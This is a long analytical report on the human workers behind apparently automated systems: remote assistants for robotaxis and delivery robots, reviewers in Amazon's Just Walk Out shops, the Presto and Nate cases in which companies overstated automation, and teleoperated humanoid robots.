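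Koopman is concerned about accountability. If a remote assistant abroad gives advice that kills someone, an American state would find it hard to hold the assistant responsible, or even to find them. Koopman therefore recommends that states require remote operators to work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the vehicles run. Operators abroad could also appeal to a ruler who doubted that local ones would obey.

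### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla gives its operators far more control over the car. According to Steakley's letter for Tesla, they can change a robotaxi's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and lock its doors. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 mph.

Tesla's crash reports show some of what happened when operators used this power. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, counted five crashes in federal filings in which a remote operator was driving:

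- In July 2025, a safety monitor in a car in Austin could not get it to move and asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, also in Austin, an operator took over to help with navigation and crashed.
- In May 2026, an operator in Houston hit a tree stump at about 2 mph.
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas was wedged between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. An operator moved it forward and touched the SUV at 0.4 mph.
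- In the same month, an operator drove a car down an alley in Austin and hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the first two cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. At that point, one Tesla robotaxi could occupy two employees at once.

The first two crashes happened before Steakley's letter of 26 March, which left out Markey's question about crashes involving remote staff. Tesla had also kept its crash descriptions out of the public federal data until May, so readers of that data could not have known before then that a remote operator was driving in either crash. According to Electrek (2026), the Houston report was the first in which Tesla entered a remote operator as the driver.

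Lambert also notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only about crashes, so they don't show how often takeovers go wrong. Tesla has not said how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can work out an error rate. Operators also take over only when the software is stuck, often in places where a good driver in the car might scrape something. Still, the crashes show that a remote operator with direct control can hit things even at walking pace, and that the 10 mph limit reduces the damage more than it prevents mistakes.

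### How Tesla staffs its robotaxis now

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a monitor. It has since removed the monitors from some cars but has not published how many still have one. Tesla describes miles without a monitor in the car as "unsupervised", although remote operators can still help on those miles.

In July 2026, Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In August, Bonk (2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision. On 3 September, Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

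A million miles is a small total. Tesla's cars covered about 620,000 unsupervised miles in the 43 days between the July and September announcements, or 14,400 a day. Waymo's vehicles averaged about 190 miles a day each in February, so 76 cars could have covered Tesla's miles at that rate.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles in October (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Even if the fleet was only half that size in August, most of the cars must have been carrying a monitor, driving very little, or both. A car with a monitor inside has at least one operator, so any monitors still at work would sharply lower Tesla's average number of machines per operator.

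In its letter, Tesla lists Austin and Palo Alto as its remote centres, with Palo Alto as a backup for the Austin service. It does not give the number of operators, so there is no way to calculate a ratio to compare with Waymo's 43. It is also unclear whether employees still follow any of the cars in other vehicles, and a count of remote operators would not include them.

### Whether the cars ignore bad advice

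The companies' main defence of remote assistance is that the vehicle checks the advice. Nalevanko's letter for Zoox says that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo's letter says, more carefully, that it designed the software to refuse unsafe path suggestions and tests this with every new release.

In the two well-documented cases of a Waymo car acting on a wrong answer, in Austin and San Francisco, the assistant gave a wrong factual answer, which is hard for a car to check. Neither case involved a path suggestion. In the San Francisco case, in January 2024, the car entered a junction on a red light. According to Koopman, a moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car.

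The Austin car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three others then passed in the next lane before it sent its question, and a fourth passed before the agent replied. The car had apparently detected a reason to stop, but the agent's "No" was enough to make it move off.

The wider problem with school buses also involved Waymo's software. Waymo said in December 2025 that a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The Austin school district had reported five such incidents in November, after an earlier software update that was meant to fix the problem. On 10 December Waymo told NHTSA that it would recall 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The car in the January case ran the same generation of software as the recalled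 vehicles, so the safeguard against bad advice about school buses was software that had a record of mishandling them.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, but it is unclear whether an assistant was involved. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

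Two cases are too few to show how often assistants are wrong. If agents answered 100,000 requests a week, or one for every 40 miles driven, and got 99.99% right, they would give ten wrong answers a week. Most would probably be harmless, and outsiders would seldom hear of them. There was video of the Austin case, and the bus had cameras to record drivers who pass it illegally. Few other places where a robotaxi might need advice have cameras set up to record a particular mistake. Markey asked every company for a list of crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a role. Motional replied that it had none, and Waymo withheld its answer as confidential.

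### Rules since March 2026

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said a bill was coming. Later, in July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a narrower bill to stop autonomous vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

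California went further on 28 April, when its DMV adopted rules that set training and licensing standards for remote staff (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. In practice, companies can meet the 30-second rule only by keeping people on duty whenever their cars are out.

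California's final rules require a special permit for remote drivers but not for remote assistants, although an earlier draft would have required one for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants need a valid driver's licence, so the effect on Waymo's agents in the Philippines depends on whether the state accepts foreign licences. The California DMV also rewrote its definitions of both jobs to match SAE's after companies complained that the draft did not fit industry standards, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

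Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines this as a driverless vehicle that has stopped in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the vehicle was stuck, what it tried first, and whether several of its vehicles were stuck at the same time. A stop does not count if an assistant gets the car moving with advice alone, so the request rate that Markey asked for cannot be calculated from these reports.

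## Chinese robotaxis and delivery robots: how ratios have changed

Few fleets have published figures from more than one date, which are needed to show how fast the number of machines per operator rises as the software improves. Waymo's February 2026 figures cover a single date. The best record comes from a delivery service in Seoul, where one operator looked after two or three robots at the start and more than 20 about two years later. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company with nearly 2,000 cars, has published less, but its remote assistants have described how their work changed as the cars got better.

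### Pony.ai's 30 cars per assistant

*Analyzing the impact of AI on profit pools*, a Goldman Sachs report for investors (Chang, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), repeats Pony.ai's statement that it has about 30 vehicles per remote assistant "in some locations". The figure may not apply in newer areas. According to the analysts' discussions with the industry, companies usually start in a new area with few vehicles per assistant and reach double digits once the software has proved reliable there.

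A few new cities can therefore lower the average considerably. Suppose a company runs 1,500 cars in established areas, with 30 cars per assistant, and 500 in new areas, with six per assistant. The established areas need 50 assistants on duty and the new ones need 83, so the company's 2,000 cars average 15 per assistant, half the ratio in the established areas.

AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026) puts Pony.ai's fleet at 1,975 vehicles on 30 June, and the investor site Longport reports a goal of more than 3,000 in over 20 cities by the end of 2026. Its rival WeRide planned to more than double its fleet in the same year. Chang and colleagues' explanation of remote assistance gives staffing figures only for Pony.ai and Waymo, not for WeRide or Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu.

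### From the driver's seat to a desk

KrASIA, a news site that covers Asian technology companies, interviewed five of Pony.ai's remote assistants in 2026, four of them under pseudonyms. Sun Jian, a former driving instructor, joined in 2021 as a safety operator, the person who rides in a test car and takes over when it makes a mistake. Sun had to take over five or six times a day and thought fully driverless cars were at least seven or eight years away. By the end of 2022 Pony.ai had approval to test cars with nobody inside, and Sun moved to remote assistance.

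Chinese robotaxi companies moved safety operators from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. Until that last step, each operator could oversee at most one car, as with Tesla's monitors. Two of Sun's colleagues joined directly as remote assistants in 2022, when many of the cars still carried a safety operator.

New assistants need a driving licence and a safe record. They get about a month of classroom and practical training, then typically spend six months supervised one-on-one by an experienced operator. They also have to learn the local roads and pick-up points, which one trainee did by drawing maps.

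This slows the rise in the ratio when a fleet grows quickly. If Pony.ai had one assistant on duty for every 30 of its 1,975 cars, it would need 66 seats and, at five employees per seat, about 330 assistants. A fleet of 3,000 would need 100 seats and 500 assistants. The extra 170 would have to start by the end of May to be working alone by the end of December, and until then each would take up some of an experienced colleague's time. Pony.ai's real numbers may be quite different, since it doesn't have 30 cars per assistant everywhere and not every car is in service, but any company expanding its fleet by December would still have to hire the assistants that spring.

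### Less driving, more passengers

The cars now need help with fewer driving problems. Pony.ai's cars used to stop behind a vehicle parked at the roadside and wait for guidance, but now they can usually drive round it. They can also get past slow vehicles and street-cleaning trucks by themselves. Assistants still help with less common events, such as a traffic officer turning cars away from a closed road. The assistant suggests another route, and the car plans and drives it. Song Yun, an assistant, told KrASIA that staff never control a vehicle directly.

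Much of the assistants' work is now looking after passengers. They call riders about unfastened seat belts, open doors and earphones left on the seat. One angry caller was riding in a driverless car for the first time and had been frightened by an ordinary U-turn. Another, in heavy rain in Guangzhou, wanted to get out closer to a shopping mall after the car had arrived, and an assistant had the car drive the short extra distance.

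Better driving software does little to reduce rider calls, which depend on the number of trips and on how many riders are new to the service. Suppose one assistant has 30 cars that each make 1.5 trips an hour, or 45 trips in all. If one rider in five calls for a minute, calls take nine minutes of the hour. If every rider calls for two minutes, they take 90 minutes, and the assistant cannot keep up. Pony.ai had a mild version of this problem during the Labour Day holiday in 2026, when its cars made about 3,000 trips over four nights after pop concerts in Guangzhou. Many riders were using the service for the first time and pressed the service button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change the destination.

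Some of these calls will go away as riders get used to the cars and companies improve the design. Pony.ai has added features for visually impaired riders that reduced their need for help. But a fleet that expands into a new city every few weeks keeps picking up new riders. The company could also move passenger calls to a separate customer service team, which would raise the number of cars per remote assistant without reducing the total number of remote staff.

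KrASIA's interviewees may not be typical. Four of the five now lead teams or train and coach other assistants, and people who found the job unbearable would probably have left.

Companies also need spare staff for bad days. Pony.ai's assistants were busy for hours when hail hit Beijing in September 2025. Semafor's *Safety fears could slow China's robotaxi rollout* (2026) reports that Chinese consumers became less open to robotaxis after a mass outage stopped at least 100 self-driving cars in traffic in Wuhan.

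None of this covers the workers outside the control room. In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*, Peng says that the operations workforce includes remote safety operators, ground support and logistics staff. He also says that the staff-to-vehicle ratio won't rise significantly even if the fleet grows fast. Taken literally, a constant ratio still means that twice as many cars need twice as many staff, although the article presents Peng's claim as a break with the old assumption that more vehicles require more people.

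### Goldman Sachs's estimate of six, then 26

Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) puts the current ratio at six vehicles per human supervisor and projects 26 by 2035. KrASIA cites both numbers in its article about Pony.ai, but they are assumptions, not measurements from a Chinese fleet. They come from a model of the per-mile cost of running robotaxis in the United States, for a company that builds and operates its own fleet.

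Goldman Sachs doesn't say whether the six cars are per operator on duty or per operator employed, a difference of about a factor of five. Its wording doesn't settle the question either, since the summary refers to a "human supervisor" and the full report to "remote operators".

| If Goldman Sachs counts | Cars per operator on duty, 2025 | Cars per operator on duty, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty | 6 | 26 |
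| Operators employed, five per seat | 30 | 130 |

The second row fits the other evidence better, because 30 cars per operator on duty matches Pony.ai's own figure and is close to the 28 moving cars per agent estimated above for Waymo. If the figure of six is based on people on duty, the industry is far behind its two best-documented fleets, and the forecast for 2035 is lower than what Pony.ai says it already achieves in some places. This is possible, because the model may allow for new deployments with low ratios or include staff other than remote assistants. Any prediction of future staffing that uses the figure of 26 therefore depends on which row is correct.

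Analysts have also doubled their estimate for 2025. That year, Goldman Sachs' *autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* gave three cars per remote operator "at present", ten in 2030 and 35 by 2040. A year later, Chang and colleagues used six for 2025. Both figures are for the same year, so they don't show that the ratio doubled in a year.

### Seoul: from two people per robot to 20 robots per person

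Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery app Baemin, has operated an outdoor delivery robot called Dilly since 2020. A year after it started work at a housing complex in Suwon, south of Seoul, Asia Economy's *Oh?* reported that the robot could not yet drive fully autonomously and that control-centre staff accompanied it. In September 2022 the company added a nearby park, where the robots carried food about 600 metres from the shops. Kim reported in *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks* that each robot had one remote operator and one on site, so two people were attending a robot that did the work of one courier.

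Regulation accounted for some of this. Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations* reports that South Korea's industry ministry decided in July 2022 to stop requiring staff to accompany delivery robots being tested under its exemptions from the usual rules. The park service had an exemption from a different ministry, which may be why it still had people on site that September.

By February 2025, Woowa no longer had staff accompany its delivery robots, and it started deliveries in Seoul's Gangnam district with four robots and a maximum distance of 1.5 km, according to Asia Economy's *B Mart Orders Delivered by Robots*.

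The latest figures cover two years of commercial service by delivery robots in Seoul. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), citing The Korea Times, reports that the robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of the original number, and one operator could supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

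The number of robots per operator rose seven to ten times, from two or three to 20. That is about what an eightfold fall in interventions should allow if interventions take up most of an operator's time. The rise may slightly overstate the improvement, because the fleet had only four robots at the start, which limited how many one operator could supervise. Over the longer period from September 2022 to late 2026, Woowa went from one robot per remote operator to more than 20, so the ratio doubled about once a year.

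Further doublings of the number of robots per operator will save much less. Going from one robot per operator to 20 removes 95% of the remote operators the fleet would otherwise need, and going from 20 to 40 removes only another 2.5%. At some point the company gains more from cutting other costs, such as repairs and battery changes.

### Why 99.2% can still mean help on most trips

If delivery robots cover 99.2% of their distance without a person involved, a person is involved for an average of 8 metres per 1 km delivery. The share of deliveries that need help depends on how far the robot moves during each intervention. If an operator drives it across one 8-metre-wide street on each trip, every delivery needs a person, and the company can still report 99.2%. If an operator instead guides it for 40 metres past a building site, only one delivery in five needs a person on average.

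The table gives the results for a 1 km trip. The last column assumes that interventions occur at random, so the share of trips with at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the average number of interventions per trip.

| Distance covered in each intervention | Average interventions per trip | Trips with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.0 | 86% |
| 8 m | 1.0 | 63% |
| 20 m | 0.4 | 33% |
| 40 m | 0.2 | 18% |

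A person therefore helps on most trips if each intervention covers less than about 11.5 metres. Woowa's figure is consistent with every row of the table. According to Rojas's headline, remote staff steer the robot "through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel", but Woowa's numbers don't show that.

Distance also leaves out the time a robot stands still. A robot stuck at a curb for two minutes adds no distance, though it may keep the operator busy throughout. The staffing ratio is more informative here. Dilly travels at about 1.5 metres per second, so 1 km takes 11 minutes, and an operator with 20 moving robots can spend an average of at most 33 seconds on each robot per kilometre. Even if people helped on most trips, they could not have helped for long.

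### When the company picks the measure

Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 delivery robots across the United States since 2021. According to Rojas, the company reported in December 2026 that a new navigation model had cut supervisor interventions by a third in its early rollout and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. The model replaced hand-written navigation rules with behaviour learned from camera and laser-scanner data.

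If the one-third cut refers to interventions per hour, each supervisor could take on 50% more robots. If it refers to interventions per mile, the staffing gain could disappear in crowded places. A robot that goes 50% faster with two-thirds as many interventions per mile needs help as often per hour as before (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). Serve would still benefit because each robot would make more deliveries, but it would need as many supervisors per hundred robots as before. The size of the cut also doesn't reveal how often robots need help, since interventions could have fallen from three per delivery to two, or from 0.3 to 0.2.

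Wang Haojun, speaking for Pony.ai, told Longport that interventions are a moot issue when there is no human driver, and that the measures to look at are fleet size and the remote assistance ratio. Wang added that companies like Waymo no longer emphasise miles per intervention. This is partly reasonable, because the old measure counted how often a safety operator took the wheel, and driverless cars have no safety operator. But they still request remote help, and the ratio of cars to assistants is a poor substitute for the rate of requests because the company sets it. The company can quickly raise the ratio by cutting staff and letting cars wait longer for an answer.

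For this reason a ratio is more convincing when the company also says how quickly its staff respond, as Cruise did in 2023. The ratios reported for Pony.ai and Woowa come without a response time.

Company figures can also leave out help from people the company doesn't employ. Rojas mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot. One of them then walked beside it with both arms around it. A remote operator would not have needed to intervene, so a count of remote interventions would not include this help.

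Woowa's claims are more credible than most, at least on the direction of change. Its figures for interventions and staffing support each other, and pedestrians in Gangnam can see that nobody walks beside the robots. But the company is the only source for the number of people in the control room.

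## Amazon's Just Walk Out: people who checked purchases

In Amazon's shops without tills, people checked some purchases after the shopper had finished. These checks could wait for minutes or even hours, whereas robotaxis and delivery robots need help while they are working, so somebody has to be ready to respond. In April 2024, many people came to believe that about 1,000 workers in India had instead been watching shoppers live.

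### How the shops worked out a bill

Amazon opened its first shop with the Just Walk Out system in 2018, in the lobby of its Seattle headquarters. Shoppers provide a payment method at the gate, originally with a phone app and now usually by tapping a card. As Amazon describes it, the system links the shopper to that payment method and assigns a temporary code, which it discards when the person leaves. Cameras and weight sensors track what the shopper takes from the shelves, and the software adds each item to a virtual basket. It charges the card after the shopper walks out.

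The difficult part is telling who took what. A shopper reaching into a shelf may be picking something up, putting it back or just rummaging. Amazon said in 2024 that its older software followed the shopper's movements, then identified the product, then counted the items. A newer model analyses all the sensor data together and works better when something blocks a camera.

People looked at the cases that remained uncertain. Dilip Kumar, the Amazon vice president who helped invent the system, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* that the software estimates how confident it is about each event. If its confidence falls below a threshold, a person may verify what happened. Staff also sampled cases close to the threshold to learn what would have made the software more confident. They did this before Amazon sent the receipt.

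Amazon sets that threshold. Raising it sends more purchases to people and should produce fewer wrong bills, so the share of purchases people review depends on how cautious the company is as well as how good its software is.

Shoppers received their receipts a few minutes to several hours after leaving the store, according to Fortune (2024). Human checks would explain the delay, but so would slow video processing.

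### From a 2023 report to a viral story

In May 2023, Theo Wayt of The Information, a technology news site, reported that the team behind Just Walk Out was struggling to control costs and to sell the system to other big retailers. According to a later summary by The Information, Amazon's team in India numbered over 1,000 in mid-2022. Its tasks included labelling images and video so that the software could learn from them, and double-checking some purchases.

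The same reporting put the rate at about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an item in a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board. Other accounts gave the target as 50. In either case, the rate was at least 14 times the target.

Wayt wrote afterwards that the news "mostly got ignored". It spread 11 months later, after Tony Hoggett, who ran Amazon's grocery shops, told The Information that the company was taking the system out of its US Fresh supermarkets. Gizmodo repeated the old figures in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion*. It first described people "watching and labeling videos to ensure accurate checkouts", which was close to the original report. It then wrote that the cashiers had moved off-site and "watched you as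 you shopped".

That changed the description of the work from checking recordings to live surveillance, and later versions strayed further from the facts. McGraw Hill (2024), the textbook publisher, told teachers that more than 1,000 cashiers working remotely in India had "diligently added up each item". Its post credited Amazon with revealing this, although a reporter had done so a year earlier. The post also omitted the date, so a figure for mid-2022 appeared to describe 2024.

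Gizmodo also treated 700 reviews per 1,000 sales as reviews of 70% of sales, which is correct only if no sale needed more than one review. A large grocery basket could contain several doubtful items, and if Amazon counted each check separately, fewer than 700 of every 1,000 sales would have involved a human reviewer.

### Amazon's reply, and what it contradicts

Amazon called the reports "erroneous" and said in a statement that its staff label and annotate shopping data, and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge of the product, said that workers in India watched some videos "after the fact" to train the software. In "a small percentage of cases", a team of "way less than 1,000" people also helped make sure receipts were right. Entrepreneur quotes Nathan Strauss,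 an Amazon spokesperson, who put the share at "a small minority" of visits.

Amazon's denial that people watched shoppers live contradicts the viral story, but not The Information's account, which described labelling and double-checking. Amazon had acknowledged both jobs in 2023, when it disputed only the number of staff in India.

The main disagreement is about how many people did this work and what share of purchases they reviewed. Jenkins's "way less than 1,000" is compatible with more than 1,000 in mid-2022 if the team had shrunk since, or if Jenkins counted only the people who checked receipts. The review rate is harder to reconcile. Asked about 700 in 1,000, Kumar said "that sounds high" and denied that it was the rate for receipts. Kumar said Amazon had tagged a significant portion of early transactions in its large shops to build the algorithms, but not while the system was producing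 the receipts. If so, the 700 includes labelling as well as reviewing. That is plausible, but Kumar declined to say what percentage of receipts people reviewed, so outsiders can't check it.

In a written statement, Amazon listed only labelling and annotation as the staff's work and said the algorithms took care of receipts "automatically". But its executives Kumar and Jenkins both said that people checked some receipts.

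Any estimate of how much the system depends on people has to distinguish labelling from reviewing. Without labellers for a week, shoppers would still get their bills, but the software would improve more slowly. Without reviewers, doubtful bills would be delayed or go out unchecked. The amount of reviewing depends on sales, while the amount of labelling depends on how much the company changes its shops. An Amazon spokesman told Fortune that new layouts and products in the Fresh shops would have required significant retraining. The two jobs overlap, since a checked purchase can also become a training example and the same employee can do both.

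### Why no staffing ratio follows

Dividing the 1,000 workers by the 30 US grocery shops that had Just Walk Out when Amazon announced its removal gives a misleading figure of 33 workers per shop, which looks worse than hiring cashiers. The calculation combines a headcount from 2022 with a shop count from 2024. It also leaves out the Amazon Go convenience shops and the sites that other companies ran, and it treats every labeller as a cashier.

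A proper estimate of the reviewers needs the number of sales, the reviews per sale and the time each review takes:

reviewers employed = (sales per week × reviews per sale × hours per review) ÷ hours worked per employee per week

The table's figure of 0.7 reviews per sale comes from The Information's reporting. The table's other assumptions are invented, including 33.75 working hours per employee per week after breaks and absences.

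| Hypothetical sales per week | Reviewers if each review takes 2 minutes | Reviewers if each review takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14 | 69 |
| 200,000 | 138 | 691 |

At the same review rate, anywhere from 14 to 691 of the 1,000 workers could have been reviewers. If Amazon had cut reviews to 50 per 1,000 sales, the range would have been one to 49.

The only sales figure in Amazon's April 2024 statement was 18 million items sold in Just Walk Out shops. Amazon didn't say what period this covered or whether it included the supermarkets. If it covered every shop since 2018, and people bought three items per visit, there were about six million sales, or roughly 18,000 a week on average. This is close to the first row of the table, where most of the 1,000 workers must have been doing something other than reviewing. But the assumption about coverage could easily be wrong, and weekly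 sales in mid-2022 may have been far from the average.

A staffing ratio for Amazon's shops would be a poor guide to staffing for robots. Cruise promised that an assistant would answer within seconds, so it had to pay people to be available during quiet periods. Amazon could let reviews queue and spread them over the day, which would keep each reviewer busy for nearly the whole shift.

### What happened to the shops

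Kumar said Amazon dropped the system partly because shoppers on a big grocery trip want to see a running total, which Amazon's Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen, shows. Dash Carts also cost less, because a shop needs only enough for its customers, while Just Walk Out needs sensors across the whole floor. The viral story had encouraged a different explanation, that Amazon dropped the system because people had found out about the workers. Human review may have added to the costs that Wayt reported, but neither Kumar nor Jenkins mentioned it as a reason for dropping the system.

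In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops and convert some of them to Whole Foods, because it had not found "the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. Fortune (2026) counted 14 remaining Go shops. According to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*, most locations closed by 1 February, but those in California stayed open longer to meet state rules.

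Other companies used Just Walk Out at just over 140 sites in April 2024 and at more than 360, in five countries, by January 2026. Amazon also has it in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses. These sites are mostly small shops where people buy a few things, so purchases are probably easier to track there than in supermarkets. Amazon still hasn't published what share of purchases people review, and it is unclear whether the number of people checking them has risen or fallen since April 2024.

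### Presto and the workers who typed the orders

Authorities intervened after two American companies described human work as automation. One, Presto Automation, sold a voice system for taking orders at fast-food drive-throughs. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

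From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto unit in commercial use ran on technology that Presto called its own but that came from another company, Hi Auto. Presto then began to install its own version. When a customer spoke, Presto's software turned the speech into text. A worker in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software spoke the confirmation to the customer. This version needed a person for every order. In June 2023, Presto began to try a more advanced version at a few restaurants, which needed a person for about 70% of orders.

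Over the same period Presto told investors that its product eliminated "human order taking", and reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Only help from the restaurant's own staff counted as an intervention. If they stepped in on 50 of 1,000 orders, Presto could report 95%, even if workers abroad had typed all 1,000. The figure was too high even by that definition. In December 2023 the company disclosed that its own technology averaged 85%, and reached 95% or more only at certain restaurants.

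In January 2023 a Presto executive complained that the company was giving investors its figure of more than 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". In August, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, Presto was still claiming to take over 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

Presto began to correct its misleading statements in October 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November it disclosed that people had to help with more than 70% of orders. Four weeks later it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants with the advanced version, and that people had to help with every order everywhere else. Investors had put in about $65 million during the period of the misleading statements, about $55.5 million of it in an offering tied to the merger that took Presto public.

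The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but did not fine it. The SEC considered Presto's poor finances and its cooperation when it accepted the settlement, so the lack of a fine doesn't mean that it thought the conduct was trivial.

Presto's next chief executive, Lefevre, argued that agents stepped in too often and kept the software from learning, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. That is a reasonable point about the advanced version. As at Amazon, part of the 70% may have reflected how many mistakes the company was willing to risk.

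### Nate and the staged purchases

The other company was Nate, a start-up whose app offered to complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. In April 2025 the SEC (2025) sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), so the accusations remain unproven.

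Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed Nate's purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Nate raised more than $40 million from investors, and the SEC alleges that Saniger also sold about $3 million of his own shares.

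In February 2020, according to the SEC, an employee of a venture capital fund asked how often a person had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97% of the time, and above 99% for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. At that point people were completing virtually every order. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later and another $5.4 million the following year. In June 2021, the month the second round closed, a Nate employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

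The fund had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers would complete those people's orders promptly. From autumn 2021 Nate did automate a significant share of orders, but it used bots, which were simple programs that worked only on websites they had been set up for. Saniger had told investors that bots crashed whenever a shop changed its site.

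A test purchase cannot expose an arrangement like this when the company knows who is buying. Saniger had claimed that orders took ten seconds on average, so an investor could have learned more by ordering at odd hours from an account the company didn't recognize and timing the result. The same precaution applies to anyone, including governments, who buys machines based on a demonstration.

In June 2022 The Information, which later broke the Amazon story, published an article casting doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate could not complete its next funding round and dissolved in January 2023. *The First Real Test* (2026), by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's disclosures, describes Saniger's case as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement. The court set a status conference for 5 November 2026.

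### Undisclosed help, exaggeration and fraud

These cases differ more in what the companies said than in whether people were working out of sight. Help is undisclosed when a company leaves out how much its staff do but makes no false claim about it. A company exaggerates its automation when it credits the software with work that people did. Fraud also requires someone to deceive others to get money or property, either knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.

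Presto exaggerated, and the SEC did not have to prove intent. It applied Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which prohibits raising money through false statements or misleading omissions, even negligent ones. The executives' messages suggest that several of them knew the claims were exaggerated, but the SEC did not charge Presto with intentional fraud. The SEC and the prosecutors do accuse Saniger of deliberate deception, and the staged demonstrations are important evidence because they are hard to explain as careless wording.

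Secrecy alone doesn't separate the categories. Prosecutors say that Saniger falsely called Nate's automation rate a "trade secret" to justify hiding it from employees. Waymo gave Senator Markey the same reason for withholding its request rate, but it had told the public that it had remote assistants and how many were on duty. If the allegations are true, Nate's investors thought that software was doing nearly all the work.

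Just Walk Out is mostly a case of undisclosed help. Amazon published no automation rate that anyone could disprove, and it acknowledged the reviewers when The Information asked. Given what Kumar and Jenkins said, it exaggerated when it claimed that the algorithms handled receipts "automatically". "A small minority" may also have been an exaggeration, but Amazon has not disclosed the percentage needed to check.

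## Humanoid robots controlled by people

People watching a humanoid robot demonstration may not see who is controlling the robot, just as an investor who tried Nate's app could not see who was completing the purchase. The person moving the robot's arms can be in another building. Tesla admitted to using remote operators only after a public demonstration. 1X, which makes a home robot, told buyers about them before it delivered any robots.

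### How the controls work

*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, describes three ways to control a robot. A preprogrammed robot follows a fixed routine, as dancing robots often do. An autonomous robot works out its own movements as it goes. In teleoperation, the robot copies the movements of a person in a motion-capture suit.

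People can also control humanoid robots without wearing a suit. The technical primer *Simulation and Human Mocap* lists several kinds of input that work with HOVER, control software from a research team at the chipmaker NVIDIA. A headset can supply the position of the operator's head and hands, and a camera or motion-capture system can supply the pose of the whole body. An exoskeleton worn by the operator can supply the angle of every joint, and a joystick can set the robot's walking speed and direction. HOVER turns any of these inputs into rapid commands for the robot's motors.

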